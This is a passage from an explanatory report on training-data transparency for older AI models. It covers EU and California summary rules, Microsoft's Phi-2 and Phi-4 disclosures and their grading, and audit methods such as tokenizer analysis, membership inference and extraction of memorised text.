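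In an invented example without interest, a machine costs $50 million, and its maintenance starts at nothing and rises by $1 million a year. The condition then becomes *T²/2 = M* in millions of dollars, so firms scrap machines after 10 years. If pollution controls raise the price of a new machine by 44%, to $72 million, firms keep machines for 12 years. A 1% price increase would add only about 0.5% to a machine's life.

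Studies of real plants and cars mostly support the prediction that exemptions delay replacement, but the effect on pollution is less consistent. One study in Stavins's survey found that regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, though it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Another estimated that the 1981 standards for new cars cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years because people kept older cars, then fell to 4.5% below the baseline by 1990.

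The most recent estimate for power plants is larger. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that an exemption from the sulphur dioxide rules made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a 60% reduction. This implies that the annual retirement rate fell from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, the average wait for retirement would grow from 25 years to more than 60. The exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimated the damage from the extra pollution at up to $2.5 billion a year. An earlier draft (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) put the figure at up to $65 billion, even though its estimated effect on retirement was smaller. The delay in retirement is therefore much better established than the cost of the damage.

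For large AI models, the effect of an exemption is probably slight. Documentation is likely to be a small part of the cost of a model that takes tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic retires old models to free up computing capacity for new ones. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm when assets last a long time, and hosted models, unlike power plants, do not.

The comparison with pollution is also weak because new power plants were often cleaner than old ones even without a rule, so delays in replacing old plants meant more pollution, whereas new AI models don't come with better records unless somebody insists on them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4's training data than about GPT-3's.

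High-risk systems resemble power plants more closely. A small vendor may find the full set of duties costly compared with developing a hiring tool, and an employer can use the same tool for a decade. The exemption also ends in a similar way. An old plant loses its protection if the owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. According to Stavins, this discouraged owners from making old plants more efficient and led to long legal fights over what counted as routine maintenance. In 1999 the government began enforcement actions accusing several utilities of passing off major upgrades as maintenance. Vendors of exempt hiring tools will have the same reason to describe retraining as maintenance.

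## Official training-data summaries written for older models

Developers of older general-purpose models have until August 2027 to publish the training-content summary the EU requires. Microsoft published similar documents for Phi, its family of small language models, in late 2025. It had already described much of the same data when it released the models, so anyone can compare the two descriptions.

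### The EU template

The European Commission issued the template for the summary in July 2025. It has three parts.

| Part | What the provider fills in |
| --- | --- |
| General information | Its name and contact details, the model's name, any model it modified, the date of release in the EU, the types and rough size of the data, the latest collection date and the languages |
| List of data sources | Public datasets, private datasets, pages from its own crawlers, user data, synthetic data and anything else |
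| Data processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Providers count the data after filtering but before training, so repeated passes over the same text don't raise the total. The middle band is so wide that BookCorpus alone, at roughly 1.3 billion tokens, falls in the same band as the web text in Olmo 3's training mix, which is about 3,500 times larger.

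Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed requiring precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to require the exact mix of data, but a rounded total reveals very little about that mix. The ranges do suit a developer that has lost its logs, because most language models from before 2024 clearly belong in the middle range.

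The list of data sources takes more work. A provider has to name and link every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If it ran its own crawlers, it has to give their names, the collection period and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, a provider only has to disclose whether it has any and what type. When nobody knows the collection dates of a public dataset, the provider can write "not known".

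The template covers provenance fairly well, but it barely covers curation and omits the split. It has no fields for quality filters, duplicate removal or mixing weights, because the Commission wanted to keep the details of curation confidential.

### Phi-2, two years later

Microsoft released Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, in December 2023. Its data summary for the model is dated 4 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The table compares the summary with the model card that Microsoft posted alongside the model.

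| | Original model card | Summary of December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the dataset | 250 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | 1.4 trillion | Not given |
| Web data | Filtered pages from Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama | The same |
| Synthetic data | Text from GPT-3.5 | The same |
| Relation to earlier models | Same sources as Phi-1.5, plus new ones | Not given |
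| Latest collection date | Not given | "10/01/2023" |
| First use in training | Not given | 1 November 2023 |
| Private data from third parties | Not given | None |

The late summary is much less exact about size, giving a range from 1/250 of the real figure to 40 times that figure. It also omits the number of tokens processed in training. Dividing that number by the dataset size shows that training went over the data between five and six times. Microsoft can't have lost these figures, since they were on the same website as the summary.

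The summary is more useful on dates, though one of them, "10/01/2023", is ambiguous. An American would read it as 1 October and most Europeans as 10 January. An auditor checking whether a benchmark from spring 2023 could have leaked into the data would reach opposite conclusions depending on the reading. The date must be 1 October, because some of the data was generated after January. Phi-2 reused the sources of Phi-1.5, which included the data for the first Phi model, and *Textbooks Are All You Need* attributes the synthetic part of that data to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023.

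Phi-2's summary does not mention computer code in its description of the data. The original card referred readers to Phi-1.5, whose data included 6 billion tokens of filtered code. In its summary for the first Phi model, written 13 days before the one for Phi-2, Microsoft (2025) named The Stack, a public collection of source code, and the question-and-answer site StackOverflow as sources of code. Readers cannot tell from Phi-2's summary whether that model also trained on StackOverflow answers.

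The worst answers concern personal data and copyright. Microsoft didn't say whether it used personal data, but wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It gave much the same reply when asked about material under copyright, trademark or patent.

Microsoft had been more forthcoming in 2024, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index's *Microsoft* (2024). It told the researchers that its data consisted of public datasets with personal information removed and synthetic text that contained none. On copyright, it referred them to licence files on Hugging Face, which they couldn't find. They gave no points for either answer, but unlike the answers from 2025, anyone could test both, for example by searching RefinedWeb for email addresses.

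Lawsuits are a likely reason for the change. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) also attributes developers' secrecy to copyright litigation. A truthful answer to the copyright question would almost certainly have been "yes", since web pages are usually under copyright.

The summary also gives no evidence for its answers, so a reader can't tell which come from surviving files and which from someone's memory.

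### A California document with European headings

The summary's numbering closely follows the EU template, but its date and fields suggest that Microsoft wrote it mainly for California. It is dated four weeks before California's deadline and 20 months before the EU's.

| Field in the Phi-2 summary | In the EU template? | On California's list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size and types of data | Yes | Yes |
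| Latest collection date | Yes | Partly; the law covers the whole period |
| Date of first use | No | Yes |
| Purpose of the selection | No | Yes |
| Public datasets | Yes, with names and links for large ones | Yes, as sources |
| Licensed datasets | Yes | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes | Partly, if the developer bought them |
| Personal information | No; it has questions on user data instead | Yes |
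| Synthetic data | Yes, with the name of the model that wrote it | Yes |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | No; it has a question on opt-outs instead | Yes |
| Aggregate consumer information | No | Yes |
| Cleaning or modification | Only the removal of illegal content | Yes, with the reason |

The document includes all twelve of California's items, although Microsoft answered some of them badly. For instance, it confirmed that it had cleaned the data but did not explain why. Several EU fields are missing, including those on languages, crawlers, user data and the removal of illegal content. California's question about copyright, trademark and patent appears under the EU's heading on copyright opt-outs.

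The EU may never require a summary for Phi-2. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than a quarter of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Microsoft reported a figure between 10²¹ and 10²² to the index, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own parameter and token counts. California's law has no compute threshold, so it covers models that the EU's rules leave out.

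Orr objects more broadly to both laws, arguing that knowing what a dataset contains gives little idea of why the developer chose it, and that documentation written afterwards turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story. In the Phi-2 summary's field for the purpose of the selection, Microsoft wrote that it chose textbook-quality and educational material to improve reasoning, language understanding and coding. It probably didn't invent this reason in hindsight, because Microsoft Research's 2023 release announcement, *Phi-2*, gives a similar one. But neither document explains what counted as textbook quality or who decided.

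Orr also doubts that more detail about the contents would improve accountability much. This seems too pessimistic. An exact list of contents would be very useful to a contamination auditor, far more so than an account of why the developer chose them.

### Phi-4's missing answer

Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and dated its training-data summary 24 November 2025, less than a year later (Microsoft, 2025). In one field, the company had to state whether it had obtained private datasets from third parties other than through licences with rights holders. Microsoft replied that it couldn't provide the information because the underlying data was unavailable, and gave "loss, corruption, or other access limitations" as examples of possible causes.

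This is a real gap statement for an older model, and a poor one. A reader can't tell whether Microsoft lost the data or still has it and can't or won't open it. Microsoft also didn't say where it had looked. The excuse is odd because Microsoft could have answered yes or no without the data, by checking contracts or invoices or asking the people who bought the datasets. Elsewhere in the document, Microsoft lists "acquired academic books and Q&A datasets" among its sources, so somebody knew about at least some purchases.

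In a better statement, the company would name the datasets it knows it bought, identify the files it can't find, and list the backups it checked and the people it asked. If it had found only invoices, it could still answer "yes" and report that only the datasets' contents were unknown.

### How GPT-3.5's missing record reaches other models

Microsoft was right to name GPT-3.5 as the source of Phi-2's synthetic data, but to know what influenced that data, an auditor would also have to know what GPT-3.5 had trained on. GPT-3.5's training data included the pirated books in Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI gave its recovered versions of those datasets only to the plaintiffs in the authors' lawsuit.

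Phi-2's record can therefore have a gap even if Microsoft saved every file. An auditor could search GPT-3.5's text in those files for long passages copied from a novel or a benchmark. But if GPT-3.5 had learned a test question and closely paraphrased it in a textbook exercise, a search for matching words would probably miss the exercise. The auditor also couldn't search GPT-3.5's training data for the question.

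The size of the gap depends on how much of the data is synthetic. Phi-1.5's dataset had roughly 27 billion tokens, and all but the 6 billion tokens of code were synthetic, or about 78%. Microsoft hasn't published the split between web pages and synthetic text in Phi-2's 250 billion tokens.

The record of the web pages has a smaller gap. Microsoft used GPT-4 to assess the pages, so the selection partly depends on another model with almost no public record of its training data. A test question that appears in neither RefinedWeb nor SlimPajama didn't enter Phi-2 through the web data, but if it appears in either, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the filter kept the page.

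Later Phi models inherited these problems, and their summaries make the problems harder to spot. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the data for Phi-3-mini as larger and more advanced versions of the Phi-2 datasets. Microsoft's (2025) single summary for eight Phi-3 models names neither a dataset nor the model that generated the synthetic text. Its Phi-4 summary describes that model's data as an extension of Phi-3's. Someone who starts with Phi-4 must trace the data back through the Phi-3 report to the Phi-2 documents to learn that GPT-3.5 wrote synthetic data for the family.

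The EU template has a partial remedy. A provider that trained on synthetic data has to name the general-purpose models that generated it and link to their summaries "where available". If a generating model was never on the market, the provider has to describe that model's training data in general terms, as far as it knows and as far as people need the information to exercise their rights. This stops a company from hiding its sources by generating data with its own unreleased model. The template doesn't cover models that only clean or label data, so a provider that used GPT-4 to filter its data could leave it out.

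The links work only if every model in the chain has a good summary. In early December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of published summaries kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had none for GPT-3.5. OpenAI has until August 2027 to write one. If it withdraws the model before then, it may never have to, even though models trained on GPT-3.5's output will still be in use.

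### The Trinity College Dublin grades

The Dublin lab also grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which uses 242 metrics. Each metric is a question, such as whether the provider gave its name. An evaluator scores the answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), gives important questions more weight, and leaves out those that don't apply. A second person checks the result.

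The metrics produce two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension. The metrics treat optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can lose marks for leaving out information the template doesn't require.

In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to assess, and they weren't sure that Microsoft had meant one of them, the Phi-4 summary, for the EU. That summary scored lowest, with 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness. The other four scored between 82.5% and 92.9% for transparency and between 71.1% and 97.1% for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest.

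By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. Phi-2's was among the 16 awaiting a grade.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
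| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The developers in the first three rows publish their training data or detailed records of it, while the companies behind the recent frontier models in the next four rows keep most of their data private. This pattern is to be expected, since a developer with open records has little left to hide and can copy most of its answers from them. It doesn't show that older models do worse, because most of the models on the list came out after the cut-off. Phi-4's grades also partly reflect the lab's use of the EU's template to mark a document apparently written for California.

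The AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) gives Phi-4's summary 70.6% for the transparency of its general information, but 3.7% for public datasets and 8.9% for synthetic and other data, where Microsoft confirmed only that it had used such data. The summary got zero for crawled data and user data because those sections were missing.

Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published numbers don't fit this. The Polish model Bielik's eight transparency scores average 93.2%, yet the paper gives it 88.0% and a B+. An average of 93.2% would be above the 92.9% that earned Apertus an A. The overall scores may pool all the metrics, which would give longer sections more weight. Phi-4 would score poorly under either method, since its section scores average 34.5%.

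More importantly, a good grade doesn't show that a summary is accurate. The evaluators don't compare the summary with the training data, which they usually can't see. Even on the "correctness" dimension, Phi-4 lost marks for missing sections and a wrongly formatted date. A company that invented a complete and clearly written list of sources could get an A. Apertus's summary is more trustworthy than most mainly because outsiders can check it against open records, and the grade adds little to that.

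The lab's criticisms are better supported when they concern missing information. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Without the snapshot dates, an auditor can't download the same pages. The researchers also found no provider that had listed the websites it crawled, though the template requires this. Some providers used phrases like "may use", which leave it unclear whether they did what they describe.

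The list of models with missing summaries had grown to 46 by December, but the lab calls its analysis preliminary, and some entries are doubtful. One is Palmyra X5, which was already Writer's flagship model in May 2025, so its summary probably isn't due until 2027. Another is Claude Opus 4.1, which may have the same deadline if it counts as an update of an older model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

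The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary in the required form, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. All three had published at least one by December. The Dublin lab could find five summaries in January, 39 in early August and 80 in December, so the prospect of enforcement probably encouraged publication, even if it did little to improve the summaries' quality.

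The AI Office's first formal requests, on 24 August, included questions about training data. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. She didn't name them. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply.

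Training data is only part of the AI Office's work. The August requests also covered security at the most advanced developers, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The office's small team may spend little time on a vague description of a web crawl when it has urgent security problems to handle.

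The Commission's notice on the template allows the AI Office to verify whether a provider has filled it in correctly and to request corrections, but the Office won't check whether the provider trained on particular works. Even in a thorough review, the Office, like the Dublin lab, could easily spot an empty field or an evasive answer but would find it much harder to catch a false answer that looks complete.

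People who worked on the data are better placed to catch a false claim that records were lost. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. A former engineer could use the whistleblower tool to report that a supposedly lost crawl log is still on a company server. Such a report about an older model would be most useful from August 2027, when developers of these models have to publish their summaries and justify any omissions.

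## What a finished model reveals about its training data

The Dublin evaluators graded summaries without seeing the data behind them. Outsiders can also check the facts by examining the model, because training leaves traces in its files and output. How much they can learn depends on their access. With an open-weight model such as Phi-2, anyone can measure the probability the model assigns to any text. With a hosted model such as GPT-4o, outsiders usually have little more than the published tokenizer and the service's answers.

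### Tokenizers and the mix of data

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text and merges the most common pair into a new token. It then repeats both steps, often tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order. Companies often publish the list even when the model is private, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

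*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of a tokenizer's merges to infer what kinds of text it was trained on. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that would be unlikely to rank so high unless the training text included a lot of computer code.

A small invented example shows the method. Suppose a tokenizer's text was a mix of English and code, with English making up a share *a*. Only three pairs matter, and they occur this often per 1,000 pairs:

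| Pair | In English | In code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 40 |
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| r + e | 18 | 17 |

The list begins with the semicolon and line break, so that pair must have been at least as common in the mix as "th":

*40(1 − a) ≥ 30a + 5(1 − a)*

This gives *a* ≤ 35/65, or about 54%. The next merge is "th", which must have been at least as common as "re":

*30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 18a + 17(1 − a)*

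This gives *a* ≥ 50%. Two merges are enough to show that English made up between 50% and 54% of the text.

A real list has thousands of merges, and each merged pair had to be more common than every other pair available at that step. Hayase and colleagues estimated the shares of 116 categories, most of them languages. Their sample texts were never exactly the ones a developer had used, so some of the inequalities contradicted each other. They therefore used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that minimised the total violation of the inequalities.

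They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. With five sources that share much of their vocabulary, including books, web pages and Wikipedia, it was about 1.3 points. Accuracy also depends on the sample texts. When they used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from under 0.02 points to about 1.7.

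Hayase and colleagues estimated that the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English, that GPT-3.5's was 63% code, and that 39% of GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. An auditor checking for bias could use such estimates to see which languages a developer had neglected.

But a developer may train the tokenizer and the model on different text. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while the tokenizer analysis estimated 23%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta used a separate, book-heavy sample for the tokenizer. Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's, so the merge list reveals nothing specific about the data for either later model. Meta copied Llama 3's first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5. In a late datasheet, a tokenizer estimate therefore deserves only a D as evidence about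 the model's data, unless the developer can show that the training text for the tokenizer and the model came from the same pool.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* tries to determine statistically whether a particular document was in the training data, which a tokenizer can't show. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues gave an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions differed between examples it had trained on and examples it hadn't.

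For language models, the simplest score is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts a text *x* of *n* tokens:

*L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)*

A loss of 3 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 5%, as a geometric average. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so the tester picks a threshold *τ* and answers "yes" whenever *L(x)* < *τ*.

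Some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy to predict, so it will have a low loss in almost any model, whether or not that exact page was in the training data. Some tests therefore subtract the loss under a second, *reference* model to measure how much better the target model does than expected.

A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more training texts. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen training text looks more like training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

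In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five membership inference scores on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's makers trained it on the Pile, which has a published split between training and test data, so the researchers knew which texts the models had not seen. No score had an AUC above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, except on computer code. For the largest model on Wikipedia articles, the AUC was 0.516 using plain loss and 0.579 using the reference method.

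Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The models were trained on a huge dataset for only about one pass, which leaves little trace of any one text. Text outside the training data also usually shares phrases with it. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article appeared somewhere in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but they had used texts written after the model's training as their unseen examples. Duan and colleagues measured the effect of this by replacing their unseen Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, at least three years newer than the training articles. The reference method's AUC on the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was now largely detecting how old an article was.

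The poor results might still have come from using tests that need little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore tried one that needs a great deal. They trained many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents. For any document, they could then check whether the target model's loss on it was closer to the losses of the reference models trained on that document or to those of the others. They trained over 4,000 models in all, with up to a billion parameters, on parts of C4.

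With 128 reference models and a single pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to test. More passes over the data made testing easier. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Phi-2's training made between five and six passes over its data, so it may be easier to test than most models.

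Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that their test most strongly marked as training data for the 140-million-parameter model. Only 713 of them were training data, so the test was wrong about more than a quarter. Picking 1,000 documents at random would have found about 500, because half the pool was training data.

An auditor of an older model normally can't use this method, because it requires the pool of documents and the means to train similar models. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well tests that need less computation can work on models like theirs.

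Testing many documents together is more promising. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. Averaging over many documents makes a small effect detectable. Suppose training on a document lowers its loss by a fifth of the standard deviation between documents. A test on a single document would barely beat chance, with an AUC of about 0.56. But if a tester compares 1,000 training documents with 1,000 similar unseen ones, the gap between the averages is about 4.5 times its standard error, which chance would very rarely produce. Unfortunately, averaging also makes every other difference between the two groups easier to detect, such as the age of the documents.

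### Why the false-positive rate needs unseen data

A publisher who accuses a developer of training a model on an article must show that the model's loss on the article is low and that it would probably have been higher if the developer hadn't used the article. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary membership test can't establish the second point for a large commercial model.

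The argument concerns the *false-positive rate*, which is how often a test gives a positive result for a text that wasn't in the training data. To measure it directly, the publisher would have to retrain the model many times without the article and count the false positives. That would be far too expensive even if the publisher knew the rest of the training data, which it doesn't. The usual substitute is to run the test on texts the model certainly hasn't seen, but this works only if those texts are comparable with the article in every way that affects the loss.

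Suppose an auditor wants to know which of 10,000 news articles from 2020 were in the training data of Plover, the invented model from 2021. In fact, 1,000 of them were. The company has lost its validation set, so the auditor uses articles from 2024, which can't have been in Plover's training data, to choose a loss threshold. The losses in each group of articles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The auditor sets the threshold at 2.77, so that only 1% of the 2024 articles have a lower loss.

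| Articles | Average loss | Share below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2024, unseen | 3.24 | 1% |
| From 2020, unseen | 3.05 | 8.4% |
| From 2020, in the training data | 3.00 | 13% |

Plover predicts even the unseen articles from 2020 fairly well, because it trained on other pages about the same events. The test therefore flags 756 of the 9,000 unseen articles, along with 130 of the 1,000 training articles. The auditor sees 886 flags, expects at most 100 false alarms and concludes that Plover trained on nearly 800 of the flagged articles, when it trained on only 130 of them.

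A validation set drawn at random from the same pool would have prevented this mistake. The auditor could have scored its articles from 2020, found the 8.4% rate and lowered the threshold until only 1% of them fell below it. The corrected test would flag 90 unseen articles and 19 training articles. It would be almost useless, but the auditor would know that. Losing the split removes the data that could show whether the test works.

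Even a good validation set gives an average over many texts, while a court may be asking about a single text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could happen to have a low loss on that text without having trained on it, and that testing other texts wouldn't reveal this.

They also reject two other ways around the problem. One is to compare texts published just before the model's cut-off date with texts published just after it, so that they are similar in age. But the developer may have last crawled the source website a year before the cut-off, in which case neither group was in the training data. The method also can't test anything much older than the cut-off.

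Another method is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign the published name a higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about them. The drafts aren't a fair comparison because publishing a text changes what other web pages contain.

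Near-copies cause errors in both directions. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. They describe how a company accused by an auditor in court could discredit the test by showing how often it fails on such examples. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error when they replaced a single token at random in training texts, because one nonsensical token was enough to make a text look unfamiliar. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, their reference method flagged fewer than 1% of these altered training texts.

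A membership test can have a known false-positive rate if someone made a random choice before training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can later rank the real number against all the alternatives by the model's loss. If the model didn't train on the number, and nobody copied it elsewhere, its chance of ranking among the best *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k/N*. Counting any rank in the top 1% as a positive therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. For an older model, this works only if a publisher happened to add such numbers before the crawl.

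### Extracting memorised text

Sometimes a model can reproduce a long passage word for word. This is much stronger evidence than a low loss because the passage could have continued in so many other ways. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If a passage has 50 tokens, with only two equally plausible choices for each, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in a trillion of getting the right passage by luck. Real continuations aren't equally likely, so the figure is rough, but the chance would still be small even if the estimate were off by a large factor.

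*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text could be extracted from 14 models, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. The researchers took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

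They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing all 50 tokens exactly, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check this threshold, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. For one novel, the highest probability was at most a trillionth of it.

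The researchers ran a second check on Phi-4, which they describe as not having trained on whole copyrighted books. This is less certain than it sounds, since Microsoft's summary lists "acquired academic books" among Phi-4's sources. The result was still reassuring, because Phi-4 could reproduce only a few famous quotations from a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. These quotations are all over the web, so the model had probably memorised them from somewhere other than the book.

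When a model recites a passage from a book, the match shows that the passage was in the training data. The main limit of this evidence is that it doesn't show which copy the developer used. A page of a novel could have come from a pirated file, a licensed ebook or a fan site that quoted the page. A whole chapter is less likely to have come from a fan site, but it could still have come from a pirated file or a licensed ebook.

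Finding no match is much weaker evidence about the training data than finding one. The table shows how much three models could reproduce of two novels, counting only passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing. All three had trained on Books3, which includes both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
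| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

An auditor who tested only Pythia would find almost nothing of either book and might wrongly clear the developer. Cooper and colleagues generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D". Popular books appear in more places online, which probably helps models memorise them. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so a failed extraction is especially weak evidence that a small, old model wasn't trained on a book.

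Longer prompts also extract more text. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A tester who needs such long prompts must already have the book, so extraction is a way to confirm a suspected source rather than discover an unknown one.

Membership tests and extraction can also give different results. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training documents that their test had correctly flagged, and none had a meaningful chance of being extracted. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

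### Inferring data from the parameters

All these tests except the tokenizer analysis start with a text that someone already suspects was in the training data. A researcher who has a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning can instead search a large collection for texts that might explain the difference.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for documents that could account for how fine-tuning changed a model. Fine-tuning moves a model's parameters in some direction, and training on any single document would also move them in a particular direction. The method calculates the change each candidate document would cause and assembles a set whose combined change points from the old parameters towards the new ones. It adds documents one at a time, taking account of those already chosen, because picking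 the documents with the best individual matches produces a set of near-duplicates.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four topics. They then hid the stories from the method and used it to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model. A new model trained on the chosen passages sorted news with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. The method did less well on film reviews, where accuracy was 64%, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data.

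This method is impressive as a way to copy what a model can do, but it recovers very little of the record of its training data. The chosen passages came from Wikipedia, and none was a news story from the real training set. They scored 1.07 on a measure of their content's distance from the real data, barely better than the 1.11 for random passages. The method is more likely to find the real data if the collection contains it, but an auditor wouldn't know whether it does.

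The method also covers only fine-tuning. To apply it to the main round of training, an auditor would need the random parameters the model started with, which developers rarely publish, and would have to account for trillions of tokens instead of thousands of examples. Morris and colleagues' method can find plausible substitutes for an older model's lost fine-tuning data, and a datasheet should label them as such.

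Other researchers are trying to read a model's parameters without running it. In an experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude had to work out what language or kind of text a small model had trained on, using only the parameters of its middle layers. Even a correct answer wouldn't identify any individual document in the training data.

### Tracing a model to its ancestor

An undocumented model may be a modified copy of a documented one. If an auditor can show that a model began as an Olmo model, for example, the training data the Allen Institute published for Olmo becomes part of that model's record too.

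In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare two models' parameters to test whether the models are related. Each layer of a model contains many small computing units, whose order depends on the random values the developer started with. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their order. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. Units in related models tend to match those in the same position, while the matches between unrelated models are in random order. With just ten units, all ten would match in order by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

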